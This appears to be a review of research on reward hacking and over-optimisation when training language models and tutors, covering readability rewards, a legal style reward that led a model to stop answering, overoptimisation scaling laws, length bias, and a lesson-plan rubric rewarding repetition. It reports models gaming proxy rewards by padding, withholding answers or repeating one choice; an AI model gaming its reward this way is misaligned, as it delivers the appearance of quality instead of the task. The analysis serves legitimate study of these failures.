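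The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty for any output more than five words longer than the human version. If the human version has 20 words and the model writes 30, the penalty reduces the reward to about 14% of its value. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%. This worked because the researchers had looked at high-scoring outputs before optimising, when the flaw was still easy to correct.

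*RLDE* (2026), a system that edits documents in steps, uses a reward that combines Flesch Reading Ease with measures of fluency and grammar. It subtracts a penalty if the text's length or its similarity in meaning to the original falls below a threshold. These penalties are expected to prevent catastrophic deletion, but the paper also checks the results with criteria outside the reward. Small losses can still go unpenalised, since removing one "so" would barely change an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

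Other recent systems set targets for particular readers. *Right at My Level* (2026) rewards the share of content words that a language learner at a chosen level should know, along with preserved meaning and coherence. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites advanced Russian for learners at the three levels from beginner to lower intermediate. Knowing which words a learner has probably met is more informative than counting syllables, and a coherence reward might at least detect a missing connection between sentences.

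### Does simplification improve comprehension?

Language models can help people understand difficult text by simplifying it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study here, a randomised experiment with 4,563 adults. Participants read passages from one of six subject areas, either in the original or as simplified by Google's Gemini, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each passage. The researchers excluded people with a background in the subject.

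Readers of the simplified passages answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The difference was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points, and smaller for finance (5.5), aerospace and computer science (3.8) and law (3.5). The overall benefit was about the same when people could not look back at the passage while answering, so they had retained some of what they read, at least briefly.

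This system was also optimised. Guidroz and colleagues had a program repeatedly revise the simplifier's instructions and keep the versions with the best score, a readability rating minus a penalty for errors. They rejected Flesch–Kincaid for the readability rating because changes in it corresponded poorly to human judgements of how easy a text had become. Instead, they used a language model whose instructions they had refined against human ratings of 129 pairs of texts. For the penalty, another model split the original into separate claims and checked the rewrite for each one. A factual distortion counted four times as much as a minor loss of precision. The scores levelled off after 824 rounds, and the researchers chose the final instructions by hand from among the best.

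The biggest improvement came from simplifying a passage about a lung disease, which raised correct answers to one question by 38 percentage points. The simplified passage is very different from text written to a formula. It is longer than the original, at about 115 words instead of 90, because it explains terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis" instead of replacing them. It also links its final points with "since" and "however". A reward for brevity or for avoiding jargon would have discouraged the explanations that probably helped.

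The same passage contains an error that the question did not test. In the original, the disease is "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but in the simplified version it is becoming more common. A reader could answer the question correctly and still come away with a false belief.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how much they had understood. Readers of simplified text were more confident and found the task easier, even in biology and literature, where the paper lists no gain in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure comprehension and confidence separately. This matters for studies such as *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026), whose two randomised experiments were designed to measure *perceived* understanding.

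*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* offers further positive evidence from a randomised trial of a single brain scan report, in which patients understood an AI-simplified version significantly better than the radiologist's original. The AI was asked only to explain the report in simple terms and had no readability score to optimise.

These experiments show that a good simplification can improve comprehension, but they do not test a model trained on a readability formula. Such a test would give some readers text from an ARI-trained model and others text from a system that also checks for lost information. The participants in the large study were paid to answer a survey and had no particular wish to learn the material. Nobody tested them again weeks later or asked them to apply what they had read.

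The benefit may also be smaller in tutoring. In the large study, simplification tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original text could answer, many of which were about dense biomedical prose. A tutor's reply to a maths error is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, and in the replies discussed earlier, reading ease was not clearly associated with quality. A pupil stuck on adding fractions is more likely to need a reason or a missing step than a shorter sentence.

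## Rewarding citations, jargon and length in legal answers

A readability score has some connection to its goal, because shorter sentences help some readers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on a reward with no such connection, which scored only the style of legal answers. The experiment involved no tutor or students, but every question had a known yes-or-no answer, so the rising style score can be compared directly with the number of correct answers. The model learned to write longer, more lawyerly replies and almost stopped answering the questions.

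### The reward and the results

Sahoo and Shenk used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The reward was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

The reward measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction, and did not count correctness. The average reply had 108 words and the standard deviation was about 67, so the length score kept rising until a reply reached about 308 words.

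The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and covered subjects such as hearsay and consumer contracts. The model was prompted to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". It was trained on 476 questions and tested on 320 others.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
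| Correct among those answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Over the same training run, the reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7.

Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong, and missing answers account for the whole decline. It is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed. After training, it answered only about 35 of the 320 questions, so its 65.7% accuracy on those could easily be chance. On a smaller test during training, it got one of its five answers right. It also had little skill to lose, since its original answers were barely better than guessing.

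In one example, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words explaining that a contract survives if one clause is invalid, but never said yes or no.

### Why the answers disappeared

The model could write at most 256 tokens (word pieces) per reply. That is roughly 190 words of this kind of text, far short of the 308 words at which the length score stops rising. The average reply grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half and exactly 256 by the end. Because the prompt asked for the answer last, replies cut off at the limit did not include the answer.

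The answer line itself barely lowers the model's score, and its two words even count towards the length score. The model loses more by ending its reply there, since a reply of 107 words scores about 0.4 less than one of 193 words with the same citations and jargon.

Length had the smallest weight in the reward but changed the most, probably because of the training method. The model generates eight replies to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average, dividing each reply's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Before training, fewer than one test reply in ten contained any citation, and the same was true of jargon. If none of the eight replies has either, their scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels length's weight of 0.3, so length matters as much as if it were the entire reward.

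A tutor's replies could lose an important part in the same way. Tutors often end a reply with a question for the pupil, such as "What do you do when the top digit is the smaller one?" If a developer rewarded length but limited replies to 100 words, the explanation could leave no room for the question.

Sahoo and Shenk say their results fit two explanations. The model may have reached the length limit before giving answers it would otherwise have given, or it may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Both could be true, because the replies that reached the limit tended to score highest, and training on them could have taught the model to leave answers out.

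Rerunning the trained model with a much higher limit would help distinguish between these explanations without further training. Most replies would end with an answer if the old limit had only cut them off, and without one if the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. Some replies might reach even the new limit, which would leave the question open for those. Sahoo and Shenk left this test to future work.

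### Is not answering the best strategy?

The paper also offers a proof that not answering is optimal under any style reward that doesn't penalise it. The proof assumes that a reply's citations, jargon and length do not depend on whether it gives an answer.

Under that assumption, a model that always answers and a model that never answers can earn the same reward, so not answering is only tied for best. To show that not answering is strictly better, the proof compares long replies that give no answer with very short ones that do, such as "Answer: Yes". But the short replies score worse because they are short, and a 190-word discussion would score the same with or without an answer at the end. The comparison also contradicts the assumption, because it makes length depend on whether the model answers.

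Training also included a KL penalty, which would slightly favour continuing to answer if the model had enough tokens, because the starting model answered 90% of the time. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the token limit breaks their assumption, but argue that this strengthens their result because answering now has a real downside. That is true of their experiment, but it makes the result depend on the limit and on the instruction to answer last. The experiment does not show that style rewards in general teach models to withhold answers.

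These details also suggest two easy fixes, which Sahoo and Shenk recommend: asking for the answer first, and no longer rewarding extra length once a reply is still well short of the limit. Adding a reward for correctness would also help, but it would have to exceed 2 for a bare correct answer to score as high as a long reply that gave no answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average reply late in training scored about 1.0.

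Rewarding the answer line without checking the answer could cause the opposite failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which the format score reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. In some of these runs, the model had learned to reproduce the pattern of an answer with no content in it.

### Measures that missed the failure

Sahoo and Shenk monitored correctness during training with a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed close to zero throughout. On the 320 test questions, the figures in the table imply that the score fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, even though the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. The score hardly changed because a model that guesses and one that gives no answer both average about zero. The share of replies with a readable answer would have revealed the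 problem immediately.

The researchers also designed a score from 0 to 1 to flag replies that merely look lawyerly. It combined the same three features as the reward, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. The 203-word reply about contracts, for example, scored 0.99 with no citations or jargon. After training, nearly every reply scored close to 1, so the score could no longer help distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones.

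A citation check did no better. It tested whether a case name had a plausible form, and all 12 names in one set of the trained model's replies passed. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. Only a search of a legal database could show whether these cases exist.

These results all come from one model, one training run and one set of weights. Other settings could produce a smaller decline or a different failure.

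### The over-optimisation curve

In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell almost from the start. It was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The reward did not depend on accuracy, so training did not favour correct answers.

Developers more often use a reward model, which learns from examples to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Its scores have some connection to quality, so optimising them usually helps at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how long this improvement lasts. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward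 models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the curve was close to

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 replies per question, then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a different formula.

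Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell less. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

This decline differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised model does get better at earning the reward, but the reward no longer matches the goal. Testing on new questions therefore doesn't reveal the problem if answers are scored with the same reward. The legal model's style score was high even on questions that were not in its training data.

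Later work examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 labelled pairs. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of pairs and K is the KL divergence allowed. By this formula, 500 times as many pairs would raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M risks over-optimisation. A developer with a few hundred comparisons made by teachers should therefore optimise a tutor against them only lightly.

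Both studies used another model's score as the "truth". They measure how far a reward model departs from the preferences it learned from, but not how far those preferences depart from what is good for people. For a tutor, the second gap may be larger, since students can prefer teaching they learn less from.

### Length as a reward

Gao and colleagues also mention that optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Lambert traces it to the people who compare replies, because a longer answer can seem more thorough to someone reading quickly.

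In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that much of the apparent progress from training with a reward model could come from length. On one set of questions, this training lengthened the average reply from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores among replies of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges chose the replies trained on length over the original model's replies 56% of the time, compared with 58% for replies trained with the reward model. On a second set of questions, the figures were 64% and 63%.

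A preference for long replies can't fully explain the judges' choices. When the researchers took the longest of eight replies from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48% and 52% of the time, even though these replies were longer than those from the length-trained model.

Kim and Seo (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. They built rewards from simple features and compared them with the scores of a 34-billion-parameter reward model, which again served as the gold standard. When they rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily.

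Kim and Seo point out that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, so the earlier study may have ended before the decline. The reward formulas also differed: Singhal and colleagues' gave lower scores to replies that went past the target length, while Kim and Seo's gave a higher score for every extra word. The two results are compatible if some extra length is useful and a reward for unlimited length eventually produces padding.

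Kim and Seo then multiplied length by other features. Non-repetition is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, and relevance is a program's estimate of how closely the reply matches the question. The table shows the results on one of their two datasets. The correlation is between each reward and the gold score as training progressed. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 on a separate collection of language tasks, many of which require a short, specific answer.

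| Reward used in training | Correlation with gold score | Sentences on topic | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.58 | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.63 | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| The same, but no length reward on closed questions | 0.97 | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| The gold reward model itself | – | 87.3% | 17.3 |

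Length can therefore be part of a useful reward if other features limit how the model lengthens its answers. Relevance also failed when used alone, so it too needs other features alongside it. On closed questions, which have a specific right answer, the best version rewarded similarity to a reference answer and avoiding repetition, but not length. The legal questions were all closed, so by this account their reward should not have included length. A pupil's question about 43 − 17 is also closed, although a good tutor may have reasons to explain more than the answer.

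The last row shows that training directly on the gold reward model halved the score on other tasks. A reward can therefore track the gold model closely and still make the trained model worse.

This kind of training doesn't have to make replies longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary training with a reward model increased the average reply from Qwen3-8B, the model used in the legal experiment, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards to discourage unnecessary length kept replies to an average of 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

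Subtracting points for length can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added such a penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its replies became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly. Training without the penalty caused neither the added confidence nor the drop in correct answers. The model's multiple-choice scores stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those scores and reply length would have thought the penalty had worked. A tutor with the same problem would give brief, confident explanations that are wrong more often.

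## Fine-tuning a tutor on a teaching rubric

If rewarding style fails, a developer might instead score the teaching itself, using a rubric based on theories of learning. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) tested this approach on lesson plans. The researchers wrote a rubric that checks whether each choice in a plan suits the learner, then fine-tuned a language model on plans with the highest possible scores. The model's score rose, but educators thought its plans were much worse.

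### How the index scores a plan

The researchers call their rubric the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. To use it, they give a tutor a short description of a learner and ask for a sequence of five learning activities. For each activity, the tutor makes five decisions:

- how complex the content should be
- what kind of thinking task the student does
- how much support the student gets
- how the student engages with the material, from listening to working with others
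- which approach to the subject to take, such as following procedures or investigating evidence

Each decision has four options, so a plan contains 25 choices. The tutor also briefly describes each choice, but these descriptions don't affect the score.

Each learner's story is based on five facts: what the learner already knows, their stage of learning, whether they work with guidance, with others or alone, how demanding the goal is, and the type of subject. Before seeing any plans, the researchers drew up tables scoring each option from −1 to +1 for each relevant fact. A decision's score is the average of two or three of these scores, and the index is the average of all 25 decision scores.

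Suppose the pupil who answered 34 to 43 − 17 is at the skill-building stage, and the goal is to apply the method. The score for the thinking task depends on that stage and goal.

| Task | Score for stage | Score for goal | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation building | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Iterative practice | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Contextual bridging | −0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Connective synthesis | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

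A teacher might begin by having the pupil show the subtraction with bundles of ten sticks, which is representation building. Two rounds of practice could follow, then working out change in a shop (contextual bridging), and finally linking subtraction to addition (connective synthesis). The average score for these tasks is

(−0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.30.

A plan with five rounds of practice scores 0.75, the highest possible.

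### Why repetition scores best

The index is a separable metric, meaning that each activity contributes its own term to the total, and changing one activity leaves the other terms alone. If s(x, c) is the score of task x for a learner with facts c, the average for five tasks is

[s(x₁, c) + s(x₂, c) + s(x₃, c) + s(x₄, c) + s(x₅, c)] ÷ 5.

The same c appears in every term of the formula, so the task that maximises one term maximises them all. Better scoring tables might change which task gets repeated, but repeating the best one would still give the top score. The formula does not distinguish between a pupil who has finished four rounds of practice and the same pupil before starting, which explains the paper's title.

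The same arithmetic applies outside education. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a viewer who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. If a film service scores a list by adding up the expected value of every film on it, the best list contains only romances. But if the viewer will watch only the best film on the list, each extra romance adds less than the one before. Under simple assumptions, the best list then has about 70% romances and 30% action films.

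A pupil does all five activities in a lesson plan, so diminishing returns would need a different justification there, such as that a fifth round of practice probably teaches less than the first. A scoring formula could give less credit for each repeat, but the index gives full credit every time.

### Training the model and rating the plans

The researchers first had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, write plans for 2,000 invented learners. Its average index was 0.29, compared with about 0.18 for choosing options at random. They selected the 30 lowest-scoring cases for correction and kept the 8 highest-scoring ones as controls.

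Because Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. The training set covered 589 learners, including the 30 low-scoring cases but none of the controls. For each learner, a program picked the highest-scoring option for every decision and added a stock description from a bank of 100 phrases. It picked the same option for all five activities, so every training plan was repetitive. The model learned to imitate these plans and never received the index as a reward, so this was not reinforcement learning.

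Thirty-one educators rated the plans in two rounds, several weeks apart. All had a degree in education and were studying AI and education at graduate level. In the first round they rated Gemini's 38 plans from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the learner. In the second, the trained Qwen model's plans replaced the 30 low-scoring ones, and the controls stayed the same. The educators did not know about the index or that any plans had changed.

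| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Educators' rating, 30 corrected cases | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' rating, 8 unchanged controls | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The stable ratings for the controls suggest that the educators had not simply become stricter. They also rated the corrected plans lower on all five kinds of decision, even though the index had risen for each.

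In every test, the trained model used the same option for all five activities on each decision. Before training, the most common option appeared in about half the activities, and no plan was fully repetitive. This change is unsurprising because the model had imitated repetitive examples almost perfectly. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that the close imitation and the repetitive output are the same result.

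Educators also noticed the repetition, which is more informative. Two human coders read a sample of the educators' comments on each plan's weakest aspect. One coder found complaints about repetition in 19% of the comments on the corrected plans and the other in 25%, while neither found them in more than 3% of the comments on the originals. The plans described a repeated choice in different words, so these educators were objecting to the teaching choices themselves.

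Best-of-N sampling would not have led to complete repetition, because none of Qwen's ordinary plans was fully repetitive. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty might not have either.

### The same task for 200 learners

The researchers then tested the trained model on 200 learners not in its training data. Its plans were all repetitive, and it assigned every learner iterative practice, regardless of their goal or what they already knew. The untrained Qwen model had used all four kinds of task.

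This problem showed up in only one of the index's five parts, the task decision, where the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The scores for the other four decisions improved, so the overall index still rose from 0.30 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at the overall index would have concluded that the tutor now adapted better to its learners.

Missing information is a more likely cause of this failure than the index. The index can explain repetition within a plan, but giving every learner the same task lowers the score, because the highest-scoring task in the scoring tables differs between learners. The right task depends partly on the learner's stage, which was hard to tell from the stories. Gemini and Qwen identified it little better than chance, as did a simple classifier based on word counts. Practice was probably the most common correct answer in the training set, which focused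 on weak cases, many of them involving novices at the skill-building stage. A model that can't tell a learner's stage can do well in training by always giving that answer.

The paper says that the model reached the index's exact optimum in every case, but the model's scores were too low for that. According to the study's tables, always choosing the best option would average about 0.66 across all combinations of learner facts, while the trained model averaged 0.42 on the new learners. It had learned to repeat itself, but often repeated the wrong option.

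An analysis of the model's weights supports the idea that its learning was shallow. Between 75% and 93% of the change in the weights was in the output projection, the final step that converts the model's internal calculations into words. In the plans that educators rated, 748 of the 750 descriptions were copied exactly from the phrase bank. The researchers conclude that training changed what the model wrote far more than how it processed information about learners.

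### Can a varied plan score well?

The researchers also trained four versions of the model on more varied plans. Each training plan corrected only one of the five decisions. On the 589 training cases, the untrained model scored 0.185 and the fully corrected one 0.40. The four varied versions scored between 0.10 and 0.25, so the best recovered about 30% of the gain. The researchers take this to mean that a high score is possible only if the plans become repetitive.

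The experiment doesn't show that variety does harm. Correcting one decision in five should produce roughly a fifth of the full gain, even if variety is harmless. The variety also seems to have come from the uncorrected decisions. If the corrected decision used one option throughout and the other four were as repetitive as before, the most common option for each decision would appear in 59% of the activities on average. The reported figure for the training plans is about 60%.

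Other evidence suggests that variety and a high index can coexist, at least to some extent. The eight control plans averaged 0.59, well above the trained model's score, yet educators rated them highly and rarely called them repetitive. These plans came from the cases where Gemini did best, so equally good plans may not exist for every learner.

The scoring tables also leave some room for variety. In about a third of decisions, two or more options tie for the best score. For the subtraction pupil, the two most advanced levels of content both score 0.75, so a plan could alternate between them without lowering its score. The program that built the training plans could have broken such ties in favour of variety.

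Where there is no tie, variety lowers the score, but often leaves it above the score of the teacher's plan. Three rounds of practice followed by bridging and synthesis would score 0.50 for the pupil's tasks, compared with 0.75 for constant practice and 0.30 for the teacher's plan. A fairer test would train a model on the highest-scoring plans that include, say, at least three kinds of task.

### Why the ratings fell

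Much of the decline in educators' ratings could be due to the generic descriptions in the new plans, and repetition may not have been the main cause. These stock descriptions were shorter than the originals and contained almost nothing about the learner. Only 3% of their words also appeared in the learner's story, down from 21%. In the sample of comments, educators who complained of repetition rated the plan 2.2 on average. Those who didn't still rated it only 3.2, far below the original 4.46, though some of them may have disliked the repetition without mentioning it.

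Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz suggest repeating the study with the corrected choices and the model's own descriptions. Adding a group of plans with the original choices and the stock phrases would show how much harm the phrases do by themselves.

The change of model also complicates the comparison between the two rounds. Educators rated Gemini's plans in the first round and the trained Qwen model's in the second, but nobody rated plans from the untrained Qwen model. The researchers argue that Gemini and untrained Qwen were equivalent on the 30 cases because their plans scored almost the same on the index and repeated options about as often. However, the index did not predict educators' ratings in this study, so similar scores are weak evidence that educators would have rated the two models' plans similarly. The descriptions are better evidence, since untrained Qwen's used words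 from the learner's story about as often as Gemini's did.

Even before training, the index had no significant correlation with the ratings (−0.15), and educators rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans about the same as the 8 highest-scoring ones. The index may be a poor measure of good planning, or the educators may not have been able to tell these plans apart. In the first round, 90% of their ratings were 4 or 5 and their agreement was no better than chance, so even an excellent index would have trouble predicting them.

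The study therefore gives good evidence that educators preferred Gemini's plans to the trained model's, but weaker evidence about how much of that preference came from optimising the index. No pupil followed any of the plans, so the effect on learning is unknown.

### A learner who makes progress

An obvious remedy is to let the learner in the formula change. The researchers rescored the existing plans, assuming that the learner moves up a stage every two activities and becomes well informed by the third activity. Under this schedule, the best plan for the subtraction pupil's tasks changes.

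| Tasks in the plan | Score if the pupil stays the same | Score if the pupil progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, practice, practice, bridging, synthesis | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Practice five times | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Practice, practice, bridging, bridging, synthesis | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Constant practice now scores below the teacher's plan, and it is still the best plan for only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of learner facts.

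The new formula is still separable, because it scores each activity independently of the others. The paper's claim is therefore too broad when it says that scoring decisions separately and averaging them always rewards repetition. Repetition is guaranteed to score best only if the formula also treats the learner as unchanging.

Rescoring did not bring the index into line with the educators' judgments. It reduced the corrected plans' advantage over the originals from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse it. With faster and slower schedules, the advantage ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, and the negative figure was not statistically significant. Changes in the rescored index were also unrelated to changes in the ratings.

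One reason may be that the new formula still has no term for how activities fit together. It rewards practice at the right stage, but not practice that uses what the previous activity taught. It also scores every plan as if the pupil will progress on schedule, however bad the plan is. A pupil who still subtracts the smaller digit from the larger after two activities would need more help with that mistake before moving on. The researchers did not train a model on the rescored index, so it is unclear what plans such a model would have produced.

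### Valid measurements and safe targets

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". A measure can be valid, in that it describes existing behaviour accurately, yet optimising for it can still harm what people care about. An index could correctly rank every plan that teachers and ordinary models write and still give its highest score to an absurd plan that none of them would write. This is extremal Goodhart, and the argument holds even if one doubts the experiment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale risks from AI, recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure that it will guide.

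The index's validity was already in doubt, so it is not a clear example of a valid measure that became an unsafe target. The researchers say the index would do well on a checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models. The only relevant warning they mention from the checklist is against reducing labels to a single number, which they say applies to the index's averaging. But that warning concerns subjective ratings on which people disagree, so following it would not have revealed the flaw in the formula.

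The checklist could have caught a different problem, because it includes verifying the quality of test items, especially automatically generated ones. A language model had written the learners' stories without making their learning stage clear. Bean and colleagues also recognise some effects of optimisation, warning that when many developers try to improve on the same test, their methods can become suited to that test in particular.

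Scoring a lesson as a whole can still matter when those scores correlate closely with scores for individual replies. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) describes a tutoring rubric that scored both replies and whole conversations, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.907. The paper responded by cutting the whole-conversation part from six items to three, keeping those about how the teaching develops, adapts and concludes. Keeping these items was wise, because the two kinds of score could diverge sharply after optimisation. For example, a plan that repeats one good activity five times would score well on each part but poorly as a whole. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, likewise warns that good scores for single turns do not guarantee an effective session.

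The index's flaw may not carry over fully to other rubrics. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz say the index has the same form as the rubrics others use to evaluate tutors and, increasingly, as rewards in reinforcement learning. One of their examples is the rubric from Maurya and colleagues, whose annotators judged single replies but could see the preceding conversation. If a developer scored each reply in a session this way and averaged the scores, repeating one reply would not necessarily score best, because the context would change every time the student answered. The average would still not measure whether the session as a whole made sense.

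The study's most practical design principle is to publish an example of a plan with a perfect score. Working out the highest-scoring plan for a single learner would have exposed the repetition before training. The researchers also recommend reporting measures that are not part of the score, such as how often a plan repeats itself. They further suggest including deliberately poor plans among those that expert educators rate, which would give the educators a reason to use more of the scale than 4 and 5.

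Another principle is to measure adaptation by changing one fact about the learner and seeing how the tutor's decision changes. Ai2's TutorMoments test already does something similar, although the researchers believe the approach is new to tutoring benchmarks. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, compares the moves a tutor makes when a student needs support with those it makes when a student is ready for a challenge. The paper calculates the KL divergence between the two sets of moves, which is zero if the tutor behaves the same way in both situations.

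Divergence can reveal something that the main scores miss. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a prompt that explained when to support students and when to challenge them. The share of suitable moments in which it challenged the student without giving too much help rose from 21% to 83%. But its divergence stayed at 0.18, about the same as for human tutors, so the model had improved without drawing a sharper distinction between the two situations. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 9% to 79%, and its divergence rose from 0.13 to 0.35.

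A measure of how differently a tutor teaches two groups of students would be risky as a training target. The tutor could raise its score by using diagrams with one group and number lines with the other, even if neither group benefited.

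## Rewarding engagement and learning gain with simulated students

Style scores and teaching rubrics measure what a tutor writes, but developers can instead reward student outcomes, such as staying engaged, solving the problem or doing better on a test. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so developers usually train these tutors on simulated students (programs or language models that play the student). Rewards tied more closely to learning are harder to game, but even tutors rewarded for learning gain gave away solutions until researchers penalised that directly.

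### Engagement

The tutor in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation, which is not a language model, teaches Python programming by picking one of eight actions at each step, such as encouraging the student, giving a hint or setting an exercise. The simulator then updates the student's engagement and their mastery of 27 concepts. Encouragement adds 0.8 to engagement and nothing to mastery.

The researchers compared four versions of the tutor over 120 sessions of 150 steps each. One earned reward only for engagement and another only for mastery. A third earned a mixed reward, weighted 0.5 for mastery, 0.3 for engagement and 0.2 for choosing an action that suited the student. The fourth earned the same mixed reward but had to follow two rules. It could not teach a concept before its prerequisites, and its actions had to average at least 0.4 over any ten steps on the study's scale of demand, where encouragement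 counts as 0, an exercise as 0.8 and a challenge as 1.

To compare the versions, Olukola and Rahimi calculate a severity index:

severity = (total reward ÷ highest total reward of any version) × violation score.

The violation score combines how often the tutor broke three conditions: mastery should keep rising, the actions should be demanding enough, and engagement should not far exceed mastery. A tutor gets a high index if it earns a lot of reward while breaking these conditions.

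| Reward | Encouragement, share of actions | Share of highest reward | Violation score | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 1.00 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.52 | 0.606 | 0.317 |
| Mixed, with rules | 12.2% | 0.43 | 0.237 | 0.102 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.32 | 0.328 | 0.105 |

About a third of the actions taken by the tutor with the mixed reward were encouragement, even though mastery had the largest weight, 0.5. The weights don't match each component's share of the reward because the simulator first multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. An encouraging message therefore adds 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward through engagement, while a typical rise in mastery of 0.01 adds 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Teaching actions can also add to the reward through engagement, but encouragement does so reliably even when the student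 is learning little.

It is less certain that a mixed reward leads to more encouragement than an engagement reward. When the researchers removed the demand rule from the fourth version, the tutor sometimes settled on a single action early and used it for 85% to 93% of a session. If this also happened with the mixed reward, a few such sessions could explain the gap between 25.8% and 32.6%.

The violation score is a better guide than the severity index, which also makes the mixed reward look about half as bad as the engagement reward, although their violation scores are nearly the same. This happens because the index compares totals that the tutors earned under different formulas. For example, the mastery-only tutor's total of 47.5 matches its mastery gains multiplied by 100. If the researchers had multiplied by 200, its index would have doubled to 0.21 with no change in the tutor's behaviour.

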